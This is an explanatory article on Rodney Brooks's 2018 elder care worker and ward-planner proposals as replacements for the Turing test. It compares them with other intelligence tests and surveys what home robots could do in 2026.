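# Rodney Brooks's elder care worker test for general robot intelligence

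## What did Rodney Brooks propose?

In July 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed the elder care test to replace the Turing test as a way of judging whether a machine has general intelligence. To pass, a robot would have to do the whole job of an in-home elder care worker as well as a person could. Brooks also proposed a second job, planning a hospital ward, for an AI that needs no body.

Brooks is an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, where he directed the artificial intelligence laboratory and its successor from 1997 to 2007, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks* page. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later two firms that build robots for factories and warehouses.

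Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the general abilities of a person, rather than a program that does one thing well. In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) described the goal as autonomous agents that operate in the world much as living beings do, and said this had always been his reason for working in the field. Researchers disagree about whether AGI has to include physical abilities, and Brooks's two jobs cover both views.

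The Turing test comes from a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. A judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and decides whether the partner is a human or a machine. A machine passes if judges mistake it for a human. Brooks thought it a poor test. He wrote that serious researchers mostly ignored the tournaments based on it, and that simple chatbots with no intelligence won them. In July 2018 he doubted that Turing ever meant the game as a benchmark, but in a lecture at Oxford that November, Brooks (2018) said that after rereading the papers he thought Turing did, at some level, treat it as a real test.

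Brooks proposed the replacement in a long essay, "Steps Toward Super Intelligence", whose title pays homage to a 1961 paper by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He published all four parts on 15 July 2018, according to the dates listed in *Rodney Brooks on the future of robotics and AI* (Hauert, 2018) on the news site Robohub. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks complained that people who talked about the wonders or dangers of AGI had no idea how to build it. He wanted to work out what was still missing, which required a concrete picture of what an AGI would have to do.

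### Why elder care

Brooks had already argued in a 2017 essay on ageing populations that much of the world would run short of people to look after the old. About 27 percent of Japan's population was 65 or older, and that share was forecast to exceed 35 percent by 2050. The number of working-age people for each older person there was falling from roughly nine to two. In China, after two generations of the one-child policy, a couple raising one child could also be responsible for four parents and eight grandparents, with no siblings or cousins to share the work.

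Brooks expected most people to end up in managed care eventually, and to resist it for as long as they could. He wrote that they want independence and dignity, which they lose through ordinary difficulties. They fall and cannot get up, or forget their medicines. They can no longer reach a high shelf, fold the laundry, get dressed or use the toilet alone. A machine that helped with these things could keep them at home for longer. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from July 2026, Brooks (2026) repeated his warning about a shortage of carers and added that no robot yet does any of the main physical care tasks reliably.

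The 2017 essay was about machines that old people would "use and control", and Brooks stressed that he did not mean robot companions. In 2018 he still ruled out companionship, but he described a robot that was much more than a tool. He wrote that it should do what its owner asks, but that in some circumstances it should not.

### A robot for an ageing man

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the second part of his essay, Brooks describes the job of a robot he calls ECW, for eldercare worker. ECW works permanently in the house of an older man named Rodney, who will have to live with it for ten or twenty years. It should be "as good as one could expect a person to be in similar circumstances". It may arrive knowing a great deal about homes, old people and families in general, but it has to learn about this particular house and family quickly after it arrives.

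Much of the early work is social. ECW has to recognise Rodney as his appearance changes over the years, tell relatives, friends, regular tradesmen and delivery drivers apart, and recognise when someone at the door should not be let in. It will rarely see a face clearly, so it may have to rely on similar clothes to judge that a person leaving a crowded room is the one who walked in a minute earlier. Mistakes matter partly because they are irritating, and Brooks insists that a robot in the house for decades must not be irritating. He gives the example of a cash machine that had asked him at every visit, for over thirty years, whether he would like to use Spanish, whereas a human carer learns which facts about a person are fixed and stops asking.

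The robot also needs to keep track of what each person knows. When Rodney's daughter arrives, ECW might take her aside and warn her that he is cranky today, perhaps because a medicine disagreed with him. To do that well, it must work out what she has already heard, whether that is out of date, and how much of the rest she should be told. It must also adapt as relationships change. A grandchild who was a baby when the robot moved in may be a doctor before it leaves, and she will not want it to talk to her as it did when she was little.

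As Rodney weakens, ECW takes over the housework. It picks things up off the floor, and has to understand that a used tissue goes in the bin but a sock does not. It fetches things from high cupboards, and later it cooks, which means judging what Rodney ought to eat. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks adds the upkeep of the building. ECW should at least notice when the toilet no longer flushes or the power is out, and know whom to call. It must also manage its own battery charge and software updates, and possibly pay its own support bills if Rodney's finances are in disorder.

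Conversation gets harder over the same years. At first Rodney speaks as clearly as anyone does to a smart speaker. Later he begins to lose nouns and describes things instead, asking for "the red thing over there". Even working out what looks red to Rodney is hard, because the light an object reflects changes with the lighting, so a red object may not produce red pixels in a camera image. People correct for this without noticing, an ability known as colour constancy. In the Oxford lecture Brooks showed a picture of strawberries that everyone saw as red, though only 122 of its three-quarters of a million pixels had more red in them than either green or blue. ECW must also work out what Rodney can see from his chair and which of those objects he is likely to want. Brooks thinks a large collection of recordings from other old people would probably not help much, because Rodney has his own ways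 of getting around his missing words.

Rodney needs more physical care over time. In the bathroom, ECW first watches whether he is steady and talks him through things, then stays close enough to support him, then helps him on and off the toilet, and may eventually have to wipe him. It also helps him in and out of bed. Brooks stresses this task because people who can no longer do it alone often have to leave home, and help twice a day might delay that for years. When ECW holds Rodney, who injures easily and may not be thinking clearly, it has to choose its movements in fractions of a second without frightening him. It also shouldn't do everything for him, because he has to stay active. ECW must judge when pushing him to do something himself is good for him and when it is unkind.

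### "Please don't tell my children/doctor"

One episode in the scenario combines these demands. ECW is helping Rodney out of bed and notices that his pyjamas are wet. Rodney realises this and asks it not to tell his children or his doctor. Brooks asks when ECW should honour the request and when it must break Rodney's confidence for his own good. He leaves the question open, but his job description for ECW already covers most of what a good answer would need.

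The task begins with perception. ECW has its arms around Rodney, who is unsteady, and has to notice the damp cloth while keeping him upright. It has to tell urine from spilled water or blood. Then it has to understand his request, which at this stage of his decline may come as half a sentence and a gesture.

Next, ECW needs to know the history, including whether this is the first accident or the fourth this month, whether the doctor changed a prescription last week, and what the children have already noticed for themselves. It should also know whose instructions now come first, because Brooks expects that to change as Rodney declines. Rodney's wishes may settle the matter in the robot's second year but no longer do so in its twelfth.

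Even with all of that, ECW has to decide whether to tell anyone. If Rodney is lucid and had a pot of tea at midnight, one wet bed is his own business, and reporting it would humiliate him for nothing. But if it is the third this week, and he started a new medicine on Monday and has been confused since, silence could do him real harm. ECW could also tell the doctor but not the children, or press Rodney to raise the matter himself and tell him frankly what it will do if he refuses. Experienced human carers might well disagree about which option is best.

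Brooks expects early care robots to handle such moments with built-in rules that depend on simple sensor readings, which will make them seem rigid and sometimes inhuman. A robot with a moisture sensor and an instruction to report every wet bed would do the right thing in some cases. He expects a robot with human-level intelligence to make a decision that fits the circumstances and to explain afterwards how it weighed the reasons on each side.

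### The ward planner

The second job is services logistics planner, or SLP, which can run entirely in the cloud. Brooks modelled it on an army colonel who arrives somewhere new and is ordered to set up a hospital or a school. His example is a dialysis ward inside an existing hospital. SLP has to specify the layout, machines, staff and flow of patients, then defend its plan in conversation with the clients and with an insurer who wants to know the reasons for it.

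The brief leaves out most of what makes the plan good. It doesn't mention that people in waiting rooms get bored, or that snacks suitable for a visitor may be wrong for a patient about to start dialysis. SLP must also plan for days when bad traffic makes several patients late at once, because a missed session can be fatal. When the hospital tries to save money, SLP must know which features to defend.

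Brooks also stipulates that SLP must design the dialysis ward as if nobody had ever designed one before. Otherwise, a program could study thousands of existing wards and produce a competent average of them, instead of reasoning from facts about people, buildings and machines. The condition is hard to meet literally, because dialysis wards exist and any system trained on ordinary text will have encountered descriptions of them. Brooks says the ward stands in for some task entirely new to humanity, so a real examiner would have to find a kind of facility that nobody has yet built.

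In a comment under Brooks's essay, a reader objected that people are not very good at this either. Their first attempts at something new tend to be poor, and they improve by revising, so a machine that got a whole ward right the first time would be superhuman. The objection is a strong one, because Brooks asks for the level of a capable person but also says that SLP must get the details "incredibly correct", which few people manage on a first try. The objection also applies to ECW, but less so, because people do its job every day and their work provides a standard to judge it by.

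### Judging without a score

Brooks anticipated that some readers would want a simple metric, like the share of judges who guess wrong in the Turing test or the number of goals in robot football. He compared evaluating ECW and SLP to awarding a doctorate, which cannot be done with a single multiple-choice exam. He wrote that the only way to know whether either is doing a good job is to keep challenging and evaluating it over many years.

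In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, Brooks decides against tests or competitions for ECW and SLP, even though the second part presents them under the heading "The Two New Tests". He could imagine competitions for the two jobs, but he fears that entrants would game them as they gamed the Turing test. He has also never much liked research competitions, which he thinks breed groupthink. He is content to let the market choose the best versions, arguing that a useful care robot, unlike a chatbot that fools judges, has real economic value.

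Sales would show that a robot is worth its price, though, not that it does the whole job by itself. By Brooks's own count, a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. People bought the Roomba because it cleans floors, and he credits it with only a little of the self-sufficiency that ECW would need. In the first part of the essay, he also complains about firms that advertise AI while hidden human staff handle the difficult cases. A care robot that relied on remote operators could sell very well and reveal little about what machines can do.

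Brooks's dislike of tests rests on a distinction he had been drawing since at least 2015, between performance and competence. Performance is success at a particular task, and competence is the wider ability that such success would imply in a person. Brooks wrote in 2017 that if somebody says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that this person also knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the caption but could not answer those questions. Any current chatbot can answer them, but Brooks's reasoning still holds. A test designed for people relies on the fact that certain human abilities usually occur together, and a machine may have some of them without the others. Brooks's favourite illustration is a program that beat MIT undergraduates at a first-year calculus exam in 1961, though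 nobody would conclude from this that it was ready for the rest of the degree.

In place of a test he gives researchers four goals, each of them an ability of children at a certain age.

- **The object recognition of a two-year-old.** A child of two recognises a chair of a kind she has never seen, and can pick out a rock that would do as a seat. One picture of a giraffe is enough for her to know giraffes from then on.
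- **The language understanding of a four-year-old.** This covers taking turns, following unfinished sentences and unfamiliar accents, and knowing from a glance who is talking to whom.
- **The manual dexterity of a six-year-old.** Six-year-olds tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks and can safely pick up a cat. ECW would need the same skills with an adult's strength, since it has a grown man to lift and dress.
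- **The social understanding of an eight-year-old.** Brooks's example is the false-belief task. A child sees a toy in box A, and so does another person, who then leaves the room. An experimenter moves the toy to box B and asks where that person will look for it. A child with enough social understanding says box A.

ECW would use all four abilities on an ordinary morning. It would draw on the last to work out what Rodney's daughter does and does not know. Brooks does not formally define any of the goals. He says the people who judge them should have spent a long time with both the system and children of the right age. He calls them "pseudo goals" at the start of the fourth part, and later warns that stated goals can lead to competitions even when nobody intends it. He adds that reaching all four goals would be only a small part of the way to human-level intelligence.

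The elder care test is therefore only loosely a benchmark. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can run two systems through it and compare the results. Brooks specifies no standard house or list of chores, and he does not say how many years the evaluation should last, what would count as failing, or who should decide. He introduced ECW and SLP as a "rhetorical device" for making his arguments. He described Turing's game the same way, though other people later turned it into a contest.

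## How does the elder care test differ from other tests of machine intelligence?

Most tests of machine intelligence last minutes and examine one ability, whereas the elder care test would last years and cover a whole job. Brooks compared it with the Turing test, robot football, and the Grand Challenge, a driverless vehicle race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He did not compare it with the two proposals that resemble it most. One is the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a house it has never entered. The other is the employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

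| Test | Ability | Duration | Judges | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Passing for a human in written conversation | Usually 5 minutes, sometimes 15 or more | People who chat with the machine | Play a character whose ignorance or odd style seems human |
| Coffee test | Finding and using things in a strange kitchen | Minutes | Anyone watching | Pick an easy kitchen, or train for coffee alone |
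| Employment test | Doing many different jobs | No set time | Unspecified | Choose a convenient list of jobs, or build a separate program for each |
| Elder care test | One whole job, physical and social, in one home | Many years | Unspecified | Use hidden human operators, or adapt the home to the robot |

### Passing for a human

Brooks complains that weak chatbots won Turing test tournaments, but the winners had mostly beaten other chatbots. The best-known tournament, the Loebner Prize, ran from 1991 to 2019 and gave a bronze medal to the best chatbot entered, whether or not it had fooled anyone. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), no program ever won the silver medal, which required fooling half the judges.

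In 2014 the organisers of a different event announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the Turing test. They relied on Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues object that Turing offered this as a forecast, not as a pass mark. Brooks had also read it as a forecast, but he misremembered it as a 70 percent chance that the machine would fool the judge.

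Language models have since done far better, and under controlled conditions. In the simpler, two-party form of the test, a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) found that after five minutes, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

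The three-party form is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a person. In March 2025, Jones and Bergen reported the first passes in this form in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen half the time. Across 1,023 games with students and paid online participants, judges chose the program over the person 73 percent of the time when it was GPT-4.5 and 56 percent when it was Llama 3.1. They chose ELIZA only 23 percent of the time, so they were not simply guessing.

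Those rates depended on instructing the models to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of its games and Llama 38 percent. The published version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), includes a repeat with fifteen-minute conversations, in which GPT-5 won 59 percent and Llama 56 percent.

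Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with no time limit. Judges averaged about fourteen minutes, and 36 of 37 correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. The researchers suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes. But they used an older model and a different persona, so their experiment cannot show how much the extra time mattered.

Jones and Bergen found that judges made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Judges who picked a partner as the human because it did not know something were unusually likely to be right. Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test now measures how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is.

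Unlike a machine taking the Turing test, ECW doesn't need to seem human, because Rodney knows it is a robot, but it does need to keep track of which pills he took this morning. The Turing test has one advantage over Brooks's proposal, because its judges actively try to expose the machine. A family that has come to depend on a care robot may not look very hard for its weaknesses.

### One errand in a strange kitchen

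The coffee test began as a prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in a 2007 interview that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee" (quoted in Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?*, 2007). Wozniak described a robot walking to a house, opening the door properly, going the wrong way, turning back, finding the kitchen and spotting what might be a coffee machine. He thought a person takes ten or twenty years to learn everything this involves.

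The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned the prediction into a test in 2012, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's explainer *What is AGI?* (2013). To pass, a robot has to enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee, which includes finding the machine and learning what its buttons do.

No robot seems to have made coffee in a stranger's home under documented conditions. A robot described in the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* (2025) made coffee in a busy kitchen. But it needed fairly uncluttered surroundings, according to ScienceBlog, and its success at recognising a white cup fell from 100 percent in ideal conditions to about 20 percent in harder ones. In *The robot coffee test* (July 2026), Gunz still treats the test as unpassed and quotes a stricter version, in which the robot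 must succeed in three unfamiliar places without a mistake. Gunz gives 2034 as experts' median forecast but does not name the survey.

The coffee and elder care tests both require a robot to cope with a home that wasn't designed for it. The coffee test is much cheaper to run, and anyone watching can agree on the result, but that result doesn't depend on the people who live in the house. In the elder care test, if Rodney asks for coffee at ten at night, ECW has to consider whether he will sleep, whether coffee is safe with his heart medicine, and whether it is the robot's place to question his request.

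### A sample of human jobs

The closest precursor of the elder care test is the employment test, which the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005. Like Brooks, he wanted to replace the Turing test with paid work. His sample of 22 jobs from an American employment database, reproduced by the Foresight Institute, includes "Home Health Aide". Nilsson expected colleagues to object that machines would never do all of those jobs, and he answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

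Nilsson first wrote that programs must be able to perform these jobs, then relaxed this to being able to automate them. One reason, MIRI explains, was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy whip making did.

Nilsson's test covers a wide range of jobs, while Brooks examines one in depth. A home health aide may visit for a few hours, but ECW stays for a decade or two and has to notice when the power fails. Nilsson's test measures the share of jobs that machines can do, which can rise year by year. That share could mislead, however, if a company built 22 separate programs that each did one job and could learn no other. Nilsson wanted general systems that people could teach to do any job, but the share alone would not distinguish such systems from a collection of single-job programs.

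MIRI suggested making the test more precise with a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and practical tests for a lorry driver's licence. Using such exams brings back the problem that Brooks calls confusing performance with competence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, has the same worry about using any human test to measure AI.

### Three machines, four tests

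Suppose three machines attempt all four tests. The first is a language model with no body, the second is a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen but do nothing else, and the third is a care robot that a human controls remotely.

The language model can pass the short Turing test if it has the right persona. It could also earn much of the credit in the employment test, because about half of Nilsson's 22 jobs, such as proofreader and paralegal, need little physical work. It fails the coffee test because it has no arms, but a blogger, philh, tested what happens when a person does the physical work for a model. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee?* (2025), he walked around a London flat, sending photographs to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and following its instructions.

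The model eventually produced a mug of coffee, with a good deal of help. It mistook a blue Thermos mug for a black French press and cocoa for instant coffee. It never found the kettle and settled for a saucepan, then had philh light a burner that the pan was not on. Readers who tried newer models reported mixed results. One said that GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes with hardly a mistake. Another said that two recent Claude models failed badly, and that one of them declared an espresso machine broken after mistaking another button for the power switch. These were single attempts in different kitchens, so they are weak evidence about which model is best, but they do show that a model can fail the coffee test even when a capable person carries out its instructions.

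The same model would fail the elder care test, although it might give sensible advice about Rodney's wet pyjamas if somebody described the scene to it. The coffee robot would pass only the coffee test. It would score nothing on Nilsson's measure, because making coffee is a small part of any job on his list, and it would fail the elder care test because it could do nothing for Rodney except make coffee.

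A remotely controlled robot could make coffee, chat with Rodney and look after him well for years, but the intelligence would be its operator's. Researchers running a Turing test can rule this out because they know which partner is the program, but it is much harder to rule out in a private home. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, an assessment of robots in 2026, counts only machines that act without human control, and the elder care test needs the same rule. To apply it, an examiner would need the robot company's records of who or what issued each command. Disconnecting the house from the internet would not be enough, because an autonomous robot might also stop working if its software ran in a data centre.

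### Can a test do without a pass mark?

Brooks offers no way to settle disagreements over whether ECW has passed. If it worked in Rodney's house for eight years and did nearly everything well, but once left him on the bathroom floor for an hour, one observer might say it had passed and another that it had failed. Brooks's comparison with a doctorate only partly helps, because a doctoral candidate has named examiners and eventually gets a decision.

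In Brooks's defence, a fixed target can quickly stop being useful. The roboticist Benjie Holson listed everyday challenges for humanoid robots and expected the hardest to take a year or more. He told Scientific American that teams had met almost all of them within three months, and he has since published a harder list. The robots may well have improved a great deal, but the original list could no longer be used to tell good robots from better ones.

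Clear targets have also done some good. DARPA's Grand Challenge was a timed race to a finish line, and Brooks himself writes that the agency's driving contests led directly to the current work on self-driving cars.

As Brooks left it, the elder care test cannot settle an argument about whether a particular machine is intelligent, but it could with a few additions. Experienced care inspectors could decide beforehand which failures would get a human carer fired, then follow robots and human carers in many homes for an agreed number of years. This would set a standard without giving companies a list of chores to train for.

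### Strength, hands and batteries

A person who uses a wheelchair may be unable to lift Rodney out of bed, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Several definitions of AGI leave out physical ability for much the same reason. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by how well and how widely they perform cognitive tasks. According to the paper, physical skills make a system more general but should not be required. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, but not in lifting or grasping. By either definition, a machine could be an AGI and still be unable to help Rodney in the bathroom.

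Brooks thinks that researchers should "ground everything in perception and action in the world". He argues that colour constancy is a product of evolution in the real world and does not arise naturally from looking at pictures online. He also thinks an intelligent being should be able to look after itself, which includes remembering to recharge, though he does not count the size of its battery as part of its intelligence. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, somebody remarked that Lee had the support of a cup of coffee, while AlphaGo had the support of 200 engineers. The engineers found processors for it, placed its stones on the board and restarted it when necessary.

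This argument concerns how to build intelligence, and it would be much weaker if somebody built intelligence another way. It does not show that a machine needs a body to be intelligent. Brooks accepts this by proposing SLP, which has no body, though he insists that it must understand well what human life is like.

Passing the elder care test is therefore better evidence of intelligence than failing it is of a lack of intelligence. A robot that did the whole job would be hard to dismiss as unintelligent, but one that failed might only have weak arms. Having a skilled human operate the same robot would help identify the cause. If the operator can get Rodney out of bed with it and the software cannot, the software is at fault. If neither can, the trial was mainly a test of the motors. This check is rough because an operator working through cameras loses most of the sense of touch.

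### What families would buy

Brooks trusts the market to choose the best care robots, but it might choose one that is not generally intelligent, such as the rule-bound early versions he expects. Davis points out that new technology often transforms a process instead of doing what people did before. A family might buy a bed that tilts its occupant upright, a toilet that washes and dries, and a pill dispenser that alerts the daughter when a dose is missed. Even if none of these devices could recognize Rodney, together they might keep him at home for years.

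A robot might pass the elder care test without general intelligence if its makers simplified the task. MIRI observed in 2013 that an AI scientist of the 1960s might have taken a driverless car as a sign of AGI, but Google had made the problem easier, partly by mapping almost every road in the country in great detail beforehand. A care company could similarly label every cupboard and refuse customers whose homes have stairs.

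Brooks could reply that these shortcuts will stop working as Rodney declines. A labelled cupboard is little help once he can no longer name what he wants from it, and a robot that still understands him will be worth more to his family. That is plausible, but the family could instead keep the cheaper machine and pay a human to help during the difficult hours. An examiner would learn more from watching the robot cope with a burst pipe during a week when Rodney's daughter is abroad than from several years of sales figures.

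## How much of the job can robots do in 2026?

By late 2026, robots can do some of an elder care worker's housework in homes they have never entered, though they still fail often. They can also remind a person to eat, wash or take a pill. They are much further from providing the physical care that Rodney would need later, such as help with dressing, getting out of bed and using the toilet.

### Moving through an unfamiliar home

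Some robots already find their way around large buildings. Epoch AI lists robots that travel between hospital floors and powered wheelchairs that take passengers through Narita Airport in Japan. Most of these robots work in buildings that somebody has mapped for them. Navigation also requires less precision than handling objects, since a robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course but can't pick up a glass if its reach is off by that much.

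Ordinary homes have steps, clutter and narrow gaps between the furniture. In July 2026 Brooks wrote that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around almost any American home. He complained that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people.

Within two months Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, had published a more realistic test. "We rented 30 homes in the Bay Area," wrote its chief executive, Adcock (2026). The robot had never been in any of them. It tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that it completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials. The Chinese outlet ifanr (爱范儿) gives the count as 237 successes in 420 attempts in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

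According to Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and it failed if a person stepped in even once for safety. Figure had trained it on the same three chores in other places, but the houses, toys, towels and bedding were new. The test therefore measured whether the robot could do familiar chores in unfamiliar houses, not whether it could work out a new chore.

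Figure's result weakens Brooks's complaint about film sets, since the robot worked in real houses and had to squeeze around real beds. It does not answer the rest of his objection, because none of the three chores involved stairs and Figure's staff set out the mess. The Chinese outlet GeekPark (极客公园) also reports in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that some of Figure's peers deny that the robot generalises at all. ECW would also have to work around Rodney's feet while he sleeps in his chair.

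### Handling household objects

Figure's main rival in unfamiliar homes is Physical Intelligence, which writes control software for other firms' robots. In *π0.5* (2025), its researchers tested robots on kitchen and bedroom chores in three real homes that were not in the training data. They scored the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink earned about 50 percent. Figure would have counted the same attempt as a failure, so the two companies' percentages cannot be compared directly.

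By February 2026, Epoch AI judged that robots had shown most of the skills needed to fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom with reasonable reliability, but it did not judge the same of cleaning a kitchen or taking out the rubbish. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95 percent of T-shirts and shorts but only 75 percent of harder items such as jeans. A robot from DYNA Robotics was the most consistent. It folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent of its work met the quality standard, though the towels were much more alike than the items in Rodney's laundry basket.

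Newer software copes better with variety. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports the "first signs" of a robot recombining skills from different tasks, for instance to use a kitchen appliance it had not used before. The same software folded T-shirts on an industrial robot on which the company had collected no folding data. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, as often as experienced human operators did on their first try with that robot, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

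These robots are slow. Figure's robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels in a video described in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), by the Chinese outlet Zhidx (智东西). This hardly matters for laundry, because Rodney can do something else in the meantime, but it would matter a great deal if he needed help getting to the toilet.

Their tasks are also short. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents four minutes of unloading and reloading a dishwasher as a long task for a robot working without human help. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a memory system that lets its robots handle tasks longer than ten minutes. ECW has to remember for ten years or more where Rodney keeps things and what upset him one winter.

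### Who is controlling the robot?

The best-known humanoid on sale for the home is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X planned to put it in American homes by the end of 2026 (Mielnik, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026). At first, human operators will control it for at least some of its work. The Russian magazine Computerra describes an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026).

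This fits Brooks's claim in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that every humanoid company's plan for working in customers' homes involved a person controlling the robot remotely, and that companies did the same whenever they demonstrated handling skills to an audience. Figure's 30-home test shows that robots can now do some chores in unfamiliar homes without an operator. But a company with a paying customer needs somebody to take over when the robot gets stuck. Even in commercial packing, where conditions are easier, a customer quoted by Physical Intelligence keeps a "remote intervention team".

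Mielnik notes that remote operators raise doubts about privacy. Those doubts would be strongest when Rodney most needs help. He might not mind a stranger watching through the robot's cameras while it folds his towels, but he probably would mind while it helps him in the bathroom.

### Feeding and dressing

In Durham, New Hampshire, a wheeled robot called Stretch helps look after Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old man with dementia and a brain injury. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that it rolls out several times a day to suggest lunch, a drink of water or exercise, and plays a video for him to follow. It also reminds him to take his medicine. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the project and programmed the routine.

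Marquis's wife Brenda, who uses a wheelchair and is his carer, says the robot saves her hours of work a day and lets her leave him at home while she buys groceries. It helps by giving him instructions, and he still feeds himself. The standard version of Stretch can also fetch a bottle and hold it while a person drinks through a straw. At a demonstration in April 2026, an engineer operated the robot as it brought a colleague a drink.

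A robot that fed Rodney with a spoon would have to notice when he was about to cough or turn his head. It would also have to prepare the food, and cooking is one of the weakest robot skills Epoch AI examined. By February 2026, no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad. One robot could grill meat well enough for professional chefs, but people had to peel and cut the ingredients first.

Robots have made progress with clothes, but mostly when nobody is wearing them. Epoch AI describes a Google DeepMind robot that laced a shoe at about a quarter of human speed, and a ByteDance robot that threaded laces through the eyelets with 83 percent success. In the elder care test, Rodney's foot would be inside the shoe. If his arm got stuck in a sleeve, the robot would have to tell whether he had caught his thumb or had a painful shoulder, and pulling harder might injure him.

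### Lifting, washing and the toilet

In January Brooks wrote that humanoid robots could not give old people any help that involved touching them, such as steadying them as they walked or helping them into bed or off the toilet. In July he wrote that nobody had a solid demonstration of any robot, humanoid or not, doing even one of the bed, washing or toilet tasks. He meant a demonstration that "works again and again".

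None of the robots described so far is evidence against his view. Figure's robot made empty beds. Stretch comes closest to bathroom care, because it reminds Marquis to wash once he has gone into the bathroom. This helps him because, as he told O'Brien, he could not remember to wash his face and armpits. But the reminder covers only the first stage of ECW's work in the bathroom, before Rodney needs an arm to steady him.

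Brooks's July claim is broader than his evidence for it. He cites no survey of care-robot trials, and a single-purpose machine that reliably got people out of bed would refute the claim. Care homes have long used hoists for this, but a hoist supplies only the strength. A human carer has to fit the sling, work the controls and watch the person's face, which is the work Brooks wants a robot to do.

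### Why Brooks expects robots to stay clumsy

Brooks explained the problem with robot hands in September 2025, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Humanoid companies hope to repeat the success of machine learning in speech, images and text by collecting enormous numbers of examples and training neural networks on them. Brooks replies that in each of those cases engineers had first shaped the data around human senses. In speech recognition, for example, engineers usually cut the microphone signal into short frames and split it into frequency bands before a program learns from it. These methods grew out of telephone research into what a listener needs to hear.

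Brooks points out that people have never developed a technology to record what a hand feels, send it somewhere else and play it back. Robots therefore learn mainly from video of people working or from human operators who feel very little through the controls.

Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see and had feeling in the rest of her hand. Each fingertip has about 1,000 touch receptors, some of which detect the faint vibration of an object beginning to slip. A carer holding an older person's wet forearm relies on that signal to tighten her grip in time without bruising them.

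Brooks also thinks the companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. Their software learns a rule that maps current sensor readings directly to the robot's next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go. Brooks is confident about both points for the next ten years. He is less sure of a third argument, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

One reader of the essay objected that enough video might teach robots to use their hands, just as text alone taught language models to master language. Sceptics had thought that impossible for a machine with no contact with the things words refer to. The reader doubted that anyone could afford to collect so much video, but Figure is trying. It trained the robot for the 30-home test on a huge collection of recorded human behaviour. The robot succeeded in 56 percent of trials, compared with only 9 percent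 for an otherwise identical model without that training. Recordings of people can evidently teach a robot a great deal that carries over to new homes.

The result is less informative about care, because folding towels needs only a hand that opens and closes, a camera, and precision of one to three centimetres, as Benjie Holson, the roboticist who set the household challenges for humanoids, had explained. Physical Intelligence took on his harder challenges in December 2025, and one of its robots unlocked a door with a key, which Holson had called "a crazy hard precision skill" for a robot without force sensing. That is a stronger reply to Brooks, but the company's robots averaged only about 52 percent across the challenges, and nobody showed that the robot with the key could open a different lock.

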